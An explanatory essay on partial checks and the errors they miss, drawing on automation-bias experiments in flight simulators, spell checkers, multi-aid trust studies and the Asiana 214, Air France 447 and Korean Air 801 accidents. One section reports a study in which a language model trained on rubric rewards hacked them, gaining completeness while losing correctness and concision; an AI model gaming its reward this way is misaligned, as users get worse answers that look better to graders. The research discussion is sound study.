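# Partial checking: what happens to the errors that automated checks do not cover

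## How a check can change what happens outside its reach

Partial checking is the use of a check that can detect some of the errors in a piece of work but not others. A check here is any procedure, automated or human, that can flag an output as faulty or pass it. Cockpit alarms, software tests, programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays and the graders that score an AI model's answers during training are all partial checks. Few people doubt that they help with the errors they can detect. The harder questions are whether anyone still looks for the other errors once a check is in place, and whether the people or machines producing the work start to make more of them.

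A simple spell checker compares each word with a dictionary and underlines the ones it does not find. It underlines "recieve" but not "their" written for "there", because "their" is also a word. Lunsford and Lunsford (2008), in *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life*, counted the errors in 877 essays by first-year American college students, nearly all of them word-processed, and compared the results with a study from the 1980s, when most students wrote by hand. In the older essays, spelling mistakes outnumbered every other kind by three to one. In the newer ones, they ranked fifth, at 6.5% of errors, and the most common error was the wrong word, at 13.7%. Many of the remaining spelling mistakes were homonyms and proper nouns, which spell checkers do not flag. Lunsford and Lunsford inferred the spell checker's role from this pattern without testing it, and the essays also differ in other ways, since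 the later ones are two and a half times as long and are mostly arguments rather than personal stories. Still, the remaining errors are much what one would expect if the students had used spell checkers.

### Coverage and silence

Coverage is the share of errors or outputs that a check can judge. The errors it can judge make up its covered region, and the rest make up its uncovered region. A check still misses some of the errors in its covered region.

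Software engineers use the word more loosely. By test coverage they usually mean the share of a program that the tests run, whether or not the tests would detect a fault there. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) examined branches, the points where a program goes one way or another, and found that 18% of the branch outcomes that the tests ran could be changed without any test failing. Engineers would call those outcomes covered, but they are uncovered by the definition above because the tests cannot detect faults in them.

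When an automated check raises no flag, the item may have passed or may never have been checked, and the two look alike on the screen. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, an automated step that decides whether a new version of a program may go out, which reported a pass after 48 seconds. One part of the gate had run neither of its two checks, because a database they needed was not ready, and another part had run six of its eight. The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so missing results could not make it fail, and it went on passing for about two weeks. Jeon added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next run completed the same six of eight checks that had been enough to pass the day before, and the gate failed it.

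That repair works because the gate can compare the checks that ran with a list of the checks that should have run. No such list exists for faults that no one thought to check for, so the absence of a flag could mean either that there is no fault or that no check covers it. The more likely a check was to raise a flag if something had been wrong, the more its absence should reassure a reader.

### Reliance and selection

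Reliance means acting as if all is well because the check has raised no flag. This is reasonable for errors the check covers, and people install checks in large part to avoid looking for those errors themselves. Reliance becomes a problem when reviewers also look less carefully for errors the check doesn't cover, since the lack of a flag gives them no reason to do so.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two errors people make when they rely on an automated aid. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, defined an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, and a commission error as following an automated instruction or warning without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. A writer makes an omission error by skipping a careful reading because the page shows no red lines, and so missing a "their" for "there" that the reading would have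 caught. Lunsford and Lunsford suspected commission errors among the wrong words in their study. One student, apparently trying to write "frantic", seems to have accepted the checker's suggestion of "fanatic". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups both errors under "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, and reports evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is held accountable.

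Only omission errors concern the region a check does not cover, and they are hard to count. A student who leaves a wrong homonym in an essay might have missed it without any software. An error counts as an omission error only if the reviewer missed it because the check did not flag it, and showing this requires giving the same errors to similar reviewers with and without the check.

The reviewer can also be an AI model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran a small comparison of this kind on DeepSeek's chat model. They gave it 30 pairs of functions from real programs, each with one version containing a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Reasoning step by step with no help, the model judged 10 pairs correctly. With facts from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, it judged 11 correctly. When the same facts were presented as a checklist of concerns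 to work through, the number fell to five or six, because the model called more functions safe once it had finished the list. This was a preliminary test with very few pairs. Their main study, with 16,572 audits and eleven model configurations, tested false notes saying that a missing safeguard was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms, which said that a safeguard was missing when it was present, never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the safeguard and found it. The main study bears on reliance only indirectly, because an explicit all-clear is a stronger signal than a missing flag. It does suggest why unflagged errors could be harder to correct than false alarms, since an alarm prompts the reviewer to recheck the code and an all-clear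 does not.

Selection acts on whatever produces the outputs, by choosing, rewarding or training for the outputs that score best on the available checks. An editor who picks the draft with the fewest red lines is selecting, and so is a company that trains a model on automatically graded answers. When people produce the outputs, economists model the effect as a worker dividing limited effort between paid and unpaid tasks.

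Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed selection during the training of a language model. Each medical question in the training data had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts a good answer should mention. A second model judged which criteria an answer met, and the weighted share of criteria met was the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues then had three leading models compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, which the rubric mostly rewarded, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91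 lower for conciseness.

These figures come from the run with the better of two graders, so poor grading does not explain them. With the weaker grader, overall quality fell about twice as much. The better grader therefore reduced the damage outside its reach but did not prevent it. The exact sizes of the changes are uncertain because the final judges were AI models and each configuration was trained only once, but all three judges agreed on the direction of every change.

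Either effect can occur without the other. In Liu and Gao's test, the functions were written before the model saw any checklist, so the list could change only how the model read them. In the rubric experiment, the reward was computed without a reviewer who could become less careful, but the answers still drifted towards what the rubric listed. A software company that trains a coding model to pass tests, and then has its engineers skim whatever passes, would be exposed to both effects.

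Neither effect is necessarily harmful. A reviewer who no longer has to check spelling might spend the saved time on the argument, and so miss fewer of the errors that the automated check does not cover. This hope is the usual argument for automating the routine part of a review. Selection is harmless, or even helpful, when work that does well on the qualities being checked also tends to do well on the others. For example, programmers whose code passes its tests may also tend to write code that is easy to read. Whether either effect helps or harms in a given setting has to be measured.

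### Adding up the misses

The number of errors that get past a review is a sum of two products:

total misses = (covered errors × miss rate among them) + (uncovered errors × miss rate among them)

Suppose a hypothetical batch of work contains 100 errors, and a reviewer working without any aid misses 30% of them. A new check covers 80 of the errors and misses 5% of those, or 4. The reviewer comes to rely on the check, and the miss rate on the other 20 errors rises from 30% to 60%, so the reviewer misses 12 of them instead of 6. Total misses fall from 30 to 16, but errors outside the check's coverage now make up three quarters of the misses, up from a fifth.

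Selection changes a different part of the same sum, the number of errors of each kind, whereas reliance raises the miss rate among uncovered errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that whoever produces the work learns to satisfy the check, so that covered errors fall from 80 to 40 while uncovered ones rise from 20 to 40.

| Invented case | Covered errors missed | Uncovered errors missed | Total misses |
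|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 30 |
| Check, reviewer as careful as before | 4 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 10 |
| Check with reliance | 4 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 16 |
| Check with selection | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 14 |
| Check with both | 2 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 26 |

Each effect alone doubles the uncovered misses. Together they quadruple them, because one doubles the number of uncovered errors and the other doubles the rate at which they are missed. This removes nearly all of the check's benefit. Selection also cuts the check's coverage from 80% of the errors to 50%, even though the check itself has not changed.

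In the example with reliance alone, the check is still clearly worth having. Even a reviewer who ignored the uncovered errors would miss only 24 errors in total, compared with 30 without the check. This benefit depends on the check's wide coverage. With the same miss rates of 5% and 60%, a check that covered 30 of the 100 errors would raise total misses to between 43 and 44, and the check breaks even at about 55% coverage. The benefit also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. If an uncovered error does more than about three and a third times the harm of a covered one, the check in the example increases total harm even though it nearly halves the number of misses.

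A check can therefore reduce the total number of misses while increasing the number outside its coverage. A single total does not show that increase, so reports on a partly checked system's performance need to give misses inside and outside coverage separately.

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) gave a sum of the same form for X-ray readers who use software that marks suspicious features. The probability that a reader misses a cancer is the reader's miss rate on cancers the software marks times the share of cancers it marks, plus the reader's miss rate on cancers it doesn't mark times the share it doesn't mark. The unmarked group includes cancers that the software could have marked but happened not to. They also warned against treating the readers' miss rates as constants. With experience, readers may grow complacent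 about the software's marks or get better at spotting its failures, and improving the software may make them less attentive.

### Why the uncovered errors are not a random sample

The errors a check does not cover seldom resemble those it does, so the quality of the covered part is a poor guide to the quality of the whole. People build checks for what is easy to specify, which differs in kind from what is hard to specify. A dictionary lookup, for example, can settle whether a string of letters is a word, but not whether it is the right word, because that depends on what the writer meant.

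The medical and science rubrics have the same imbalance. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the grader had to look for, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. Their explanation is that one can list the facts an answer should include, but hardly every way it can be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics written by physicians, at 76.1% against 22.5%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

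*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes as a rule of thumb that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is roughly right, AI systems will improve fastest where checks are easy to write, and good results on checked work will become a less and less reliable guide to performance on unchecked work.

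Errors that a check does not cover may also be harder for the human reviewer to catch, even if the reviewer does not rely on the check. Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with made-up but realistic rates for readers looking for cancers. On easy cases, readers missed 14% of cancers when the software marked them and 18% when it did not. On difficult cases, they missed 40% and 90%. With nine easy cases to every difficult one, reducing the software's failures on easy cases to a tenth lowered the overall miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%. Extending a check helps most on the cases where people do badly without it, and those tend to be the cases where the check is hardest to build.

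The gap between 40% and 90% could arise because readers rely on the software and become less careful when it flags nothing. Strigini and colleagues point out that it could also arise without the software influencing readers at all, if the difficult cases include some that both the reader and the software miss and others that both catch. A high miss rate among unflagged errors is compatible with either explanation, and distinguishing them requires a comparison with reviewers who face the same errors unaided.

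## Simulated flight: an aid that fails to announce six events in a hundred

Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid on the same problems. Each of 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. Each time they passed a waypoint on a map, they also had to press one of two buttons, depending on the waypoint's colour. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the matching button, or a reset button if three gauges did so at once. A gauge that a student ignored returned to normal after ten seconds.

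The eight flights contained 100 such events. Half the students had an aid, an on-screen panel that announced events and told them what to do. It handled 88 events correctly, displayed nothing for six, and for the other six gave a directive that the map or the gauges contradicted. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that their other instruments were always accurate. A student who kept watching the instruments could therefore have caught all of the aid's failures.

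Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (about 41%) and the unaided students 0.18 (about 3%). Because the unaided students missed so few, nearly all the aided group's misses were omission errors in the strict sense. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

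| Events | Aided group | Unaided group |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 silent | 3.56 noticed | 5.82 noticed |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 not followed | 6 (no directive to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Over all 100 events, the aided group did better by about five events. The unaided group's total adds up only if Skitka credited it with all six wrong-directive events, which seems fair, because a student without the aid could not be misled by it. The abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), reports that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the totals in the NASA report favor the aided group.

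The students thought the aid was worse than it was, so overconfidence in it does not explain why they missed two in five of the events it failed to announce. In a questionnaire after the flights, they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underrated the accuracy of its directives by about as much.

Other questionnaire answers fit the misses better. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints missed more of the silent events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of the wrong directives (0.66). Students who gave higher estimates of the aid's failure rate tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, according to the signs in Skitka's table, although her text describes the opposite relationship. So trust may still help explain why some students missed more than others, even though the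 group underrated the aid overall. These correlations come from 39 people who answered after flying, and relying on the aid may have changed how some of them described it.

The events that the aid failed to announce were of the same three types that it usually announced, so they were misses within its coverage, and a student had no way to predict them. The user of a spell checker, by contrast, can learn that it never flags homonyms and look for those. The experiment measured what happens when people cannot tell which problems the aid will miss. A reviewer who knows what a check does not cover might do better.

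### When the aid stops paying

Skitka's figures allow a rough estimate of how many silent events an aid like this can have before it does more harm than good. On the events it announced correctly, the aid raised the number of correct responses by 11.18 out of 88, a gain of about 0.127 per event. On the silent events, it lowered the number noticed by 2.26 out of six, a loss of about 0.377 per event. Each silent event therefore cancels the gain on about three announced ones. An aid that gave no wrong directives would break even when

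silent share × 0.377 = announced share × 0.127

which puts the silent share at about 25%. If the aid also gives six wrong directives in every 100 events, as Skitka's did, it breaks even sooner, at about 16 silent events. Her aid had six, comfortably below either figure.

The invented example of reliance in the previous section broke even at about 55% coverage, while this one breaks even at about 75%. Skitka's students were good at the task without help, so the aid could prevent fewer errors on the events it announced and cause more on the others.

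The estimate assumes that people would behave the same way however often the aid was silent. Students who met 25 silent events in 100 would probably notice and watch the instruments more closely, which would keep the aid worthwhile at a higher rate of silent events. Skitka also scored the two kinds of event differently. On a silent event, any button press counted as noticing it, even the wrong one, whereas on the other events only correct responses counted. The unaided students noticed 97% of the silent events but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary ones, so some of their responses to silent events were probably wrong too. If about 84% of both groups' responses to silent events were correct, as those two figures suggest, the loss per silent event shrinks to about 0.32 and the break-even point rises from 25% to about 29%.

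The sum also gives every error the same weight. With Skitka's actual mix of events, the aid's advantage disappears if missing an event the aid did not announce counts a little over three times as much as any other error.

### A second person, a warning and a prompt

Skitka's second experiment tested three ways of reducing the errors. It used the same simulator, this time over four flights, in which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties.

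The crews also received different training. Some were told only that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others were told that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, including by watching the instruments when the aid gave no prompt. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

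None of this significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Commission errors averaged 3.25, and only the training about the two kinds of error reduced them. Crews who received that training averaged 2.59, compared with 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training.

Two of the measures unsurprisingly failed to reduce omissions. The word "Verify" appeared only with a directive, and the instruction to check every directive also applied only when there was one, so neither could help during a silent event. The training about errors and the second crew member could both have helped with silent events, so their failure is more informative. With 96 crews spread over twelve combinations of conditions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic, so a partner with nothing else to do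 might have caught more. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes of light in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone, apparently because each person made less effort.

The students were novices, but professional pilots make similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots for both kinds of error in simulated glass cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, one scenario included a false engine-fire message. The pilots had been reminded before flying that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to the message, yet afterwards they answered in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they evidently knew the rule but did not apply it. This was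 a commission error, so it does not show how many events pilots miss when the automation fails to announce them. A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that automation bias persisted in two-pilot crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

### Complacency or a sensible division of attention

Skitka's students were busy with the joystick throughout, and other experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulator in four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, while for others it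 switched between the two every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The participants were able to do the monitoring, but they did less of it when they had other work and the automation was steady. Skitka's aid was steady in the same sense, because its failures were spread evenly over the flights.

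Psychologists call this complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less often than the task requires. In an influential review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that operators with both manual and automated tasks shift their attention towards the manual ones, which suffer at once if neglected. On this account, people can neglect automation they believe is imperfect because they have something more pressing to do. This would explain why Skitka's students missed the aid's failures even though they underrated it.

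Eye-tracking studies support this explanation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises work in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two attempts to solve the problem by moving that display to the centre of the screen failed. In another experiment it reviews, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

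The psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not by themselves show complacency. Looking at one instrument takes time away from the others, so an ideal observer would check a nearly always correct source only occasionally and would miss some of its failures. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often people should have looked and show that they looked less often.

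Suppose a student glances at the gauges at regular intervals and each red-zone event lasts ten seconds, as in Skitka's simulator. A student who looks every ten seconds catches every event, while one who looks every 17 seconds catches 59% of them, the same proportion of unannounced events that the aided group caught. A miss rate that looks like gross neglect could therefore come from glancing somewhat less often, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the student does with the time saved.

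Skitka's results suggest that the students did not gain much from that time. Their tracking was not significantly better than that of the unaided students, and they rated the task as equally difficult and reported as much effort. The unaided students noticed 97% of the same events by watching the instruments closely, and their tracking was not measurably worse. The aided students could apparently have done the same, and they had the aid's announcements as well. This is evidence against the idea that they were dividing their attention in the best possible way, but it is not conclusive. Skitka did not specify how much tracking accuracy was worth giving up to notice one more event, so there is no single best strategy to compare theirs with.

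Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and calculated which way had the lowest penalty. In their model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

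The evidence that people monitor less is strong. The evidence that they monitor less than they should is weaker and depends on how much one assumes missed events matter relative to other tasks. The remedy may depend on why people monitor less. If they neglect the instruments because they have misjudged the risk, teaching them about the risk should help. If they neglect them because they gain more by attending to other tasks, teaching will help only if it changes how they weigh those tasks. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but had no detectable effect on omissions, which fits the second explanation better.

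### Several aids on one panel

Many workplaces have several automated aids, some much better than others. Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid by its own record, from system-wide trust, in which the performance of one aid affects how people treat the rest. When checking is partial, people with system-wide trust might let a good check in one area reassure them about another where the check is poor.

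The early evidence favoured component-specific trust. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) describe experiments from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray had participants supervise a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. When one subsystem sometimes failed, participants' trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

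Later studies mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while tracking a target. Each gauge had its own aid, one more reliable than the other. The participants' behaviour suggested that they had formed a single estimate of reliability from their experience of both aids. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, found a similar result with four simulated drones that identified targets as friendly or hostile. When one drone was inaccurate and participants could see performance information, they rated the three perfect drones as less trustworthy and spent more time verifying images.

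It is hard to get people to judge each aid separately. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted drones as a group even when the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. In their own experiment, 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through voice assistants. All four lighting systems worked perfectly in the first half, and then one became 60% reliable. When a single voice spoke for every room, the students' trust ratings changed for all four systems. When each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty system.

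The students' use of the lights was less affected. Whether they heard one voice or four, they reduced their use of the faulty system only. People can therefore say they trust a whole system less while still using its parts selectively, at least in an easy task where they can see which light is wrong. It is therefore risky to infer reliance from trust ratings alone, as a study of airline passengers had to do. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* found that after a fault with the oxygen masks, passengers' trust in unrelated devices fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks. Passengers operate none of these devices, so the result shows only a change of attitude.

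Most of these experiments measured how a bad aid lowers trust in good ones, which leads to unnecessary checking. For errors outside a check's coverage, the concern is instead that a good aid makes people careless about things that a bad aid monitors or that no aid monitors. Keller and Rice's result implies some of this, because anyone who uses one average figure for two unequal aids must be overrating the worse one. But both of their gauges had an aid, as did all four drones, so these experiments do not show how people treat a gauge with no aid when the gauges next to it have excellent ones.

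The way an aid fails also affects how people use it. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) gave participants eight gauges, seven with perfect aids and one with an aid that was 70% reliable. The faulty aid either missed problems or raised false alarms. Both faults reduced people's dependence on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more.

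One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made misses and false alarms equally conspicuous to 68 people who used a collision-avoidance aid to monitor simulated drones. Trust then fell by a similar amount with either kind of error, but behaviour still differed in a sensible way. People whose aid was prone to misses were more willing to act on its alarms and less willing to assume that all was well without one, and those whose aid was prone to false alarms did the reverse.

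This is encouraging because it suggests that people rely less on an aid's silence once they have seen it miss things. But misses are seldom as obvious as Jackson and colleagues made them. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that entered the red zone without an alert was back to normal ten seconds later, and a student who had been watching the joystick target could not have known that anything had happened.

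## Cockpit accidents: protections that were off or silent in one mode

Skitka's students could not tell which events their aid would miss. Airline pilots should have an advantage, because a cockpit's automatic protections stop working under specific conditions that the designers know. A pilot who knows those conditions and recognizes when one applies can watch more closely while a protection is missing.

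Many of the conditions depend on modes. A mode is a setting in which a system follows a particular set of rules, so the same lever or button can do different things in different modes. A mode error occurs when someone acts on the belief that a system is in one mode, with that mode's protections, when it is in another.

### What pilots failed to predict or notice

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots use the flight management system, which can steer an airliner along a planned route and control its height and speed. They first sent a survey to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300. Only 135 replied, so pilots who had met problems may be overrepresented. Two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Twenty-eight reports described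 mode changes that no pilot had commanded, and three described partial failures after which the pilots could not tell which parts of the system were still working.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots each fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown automated cockpits in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but most did badly on unusual ones.

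| Task | Pilots who succeeded, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name both main autothrottle indications during the takeoff roll | 5 |
| Say at what height the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the descent | 3 |

The autothrottle moves the engines' thrust levers automatically. Below 64 knots on takeoff, it moves them to takeoff thrust and will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who wants to stop must disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left this step out. When Sarter and Woods asked them directly about it, three realised they had forgotten it, and two said they might hold the levers back by hand. Four pilots got it right, but one of them thought he was following standard procedure and did not know the reason. The pilots were answering a question, and some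 might have reacted correctly if they had felt the levers move.

Later in the flight, the experimenters switched off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator and the steering bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods did not measure these delays precisely. They concluded that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to show that something is wrong.

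The flight was designed around known trouble spots, so these shares are not error rates for ordinary flying. The results suggest that mode errors include omissions. With older devices, which changed mode only on command, the typical mistake was taking the wrong action. When a system can change mode by itself, a pilot can also make a mistake by failing to act.

### Asiana 214: automatic speed control in HOLD

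On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The 777's autothrottle normally holds the speed the pilots select. Even when disconnected, it can "wake up" and add thrust if the aircraft becomes too slow. It does neither in HOLD mode, and the thrust levers stay where the pilot puts them. According to the NTSB investigator Roger Cox, Boeing created this exception so that pilots could adjust the thrust for a while without disconnecting the autothrottle.

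*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) follows the NTSB's account of the approach. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying, an experienced captain training on the 777, selected "flight level change" mode to descend faster. He had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, as planned, but it was falling quickly with the engines still at idle. A warning went off at 120 knots. The instructor in the other seat pushed the levers forward at 114 knots, too late to climb away.

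The cockpit display showed the change to HOLD, but none of the three pilots present noticed it. The pilot flying had not announced that he had selected flight level change, and the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides show that the instructor was setting the flaps at about the same time. HOLD also had two meanings. The autothrottle had been in HOLD a few minutes earlier, when the autopilot was keeping the speed steady by raising and lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, HOLD meant that nothing automatic was controlling the speed.

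The pilot flying told investigators he believed the autothrottle was "always working". Informa Markets reports that an instructor had "astonished" him by demonstrating the wake-up feature in a simulator, but that neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned the exception. He had seen the protection work without learning when it would not, which may well have made him rely on it more. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also did not understand the feature on the similar Boeing 787.

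The automatic speed control could also have resumed by accident. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both off for a visual approach and then turning one back on. This crew followed the practice loosely, and the two flight directors were never off together.

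According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, the crew monitored the speed inadequately, and they were slow to abandon the landing. The complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, was a contributing factor. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation.

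In Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox estimates that low-speed protection in HOLD would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident". AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that Asiana blamed the autothrottle and a low-speed alert that came too late, while Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that the crew had received. Both can be true, because the crew had enough information to notice the falling speed, and the automation that could have compensated when they missed it was inactive.

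### Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped during the stall

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. It had two protections against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The first was that the flight computers normally limit this angle, called the angle of attack, whatever the pilot does with the controls. The second was an audible stall warning.

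Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to "alternate law", a set of control rules without the angle-of-attack limit. One copilot read the words "alternate law" aloud within seconds. The other kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never referred to it. The warning stopped seconds after the captain returned to the cockpit from his rest, while the aircraft was still stalled and the situation was getting worse. The measured airspeed had fallen below 60 knots, and at such speeds the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and ignore them. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, as he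 needed to do to recover, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The pilots had no indication that the warning had stopped for lack of valid data, and the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack. But the silence can explain only part of what happened, because the crew had not responded to the 54 seconds of warning before it. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official report, the crew either thought the warnings were false or mistook the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of flying too fast.

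France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, also emphasized other factors. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), it concluded that the accident resulted from a succession of events that began with the inconsistent speeds and the "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The BEA did, though, list the difficulty of understanding what alternate law implied as one possible reason the crew failed to recognise the stall. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that it also recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

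### Korean Air 801: an altitude warning switched off around Guam

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into the ground while approaching Guam in bad weather, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The missing protection was on the ground, in the air traffic controllers' radar computers, which can compare an aircraft's reported altitude with the minimum safe altitude and alert the controller, who then warns the pilots by radio.

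At Guam, this system could raise an alert in almost none of the airspace. *FlightGlobal*'s early report called the fault a software error, but the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) found that someone had made the change intentionally. FAA's *Boeing 747-300* says the agency had inhibited the warning "due to reliability concerns". The pilots had no sign of this because the system sends nothing to the cockpit. To a controller, a screen without an alert would have looked much the same whether the aircraft was safe or the warning was off.

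According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. The inhibited warning and the FAA's failure to manage the system adequately were contributing factors.

The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces an estimate that a working system would have raised an alert about 64 seconds before impact, over three times the 20 seconds in the Asiana estimate. But the protection at Guam was less direct. The Asiana autothrottle would have added thrust itself, whereas the Guam controller would have had to notice the alert and radio the crew, who would then have had to climb.

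The NTSB also criticised the approach controller, who stopped monitoring the flight after passing it to the airport tower. The NTSB gave no reason for this in its finding, so the lapse is not evidence that he was relying on the altitude warning to catch any problem, though he might have been. The NTSB thought that following procedures strictly might have prevented the accident or made it less severe.

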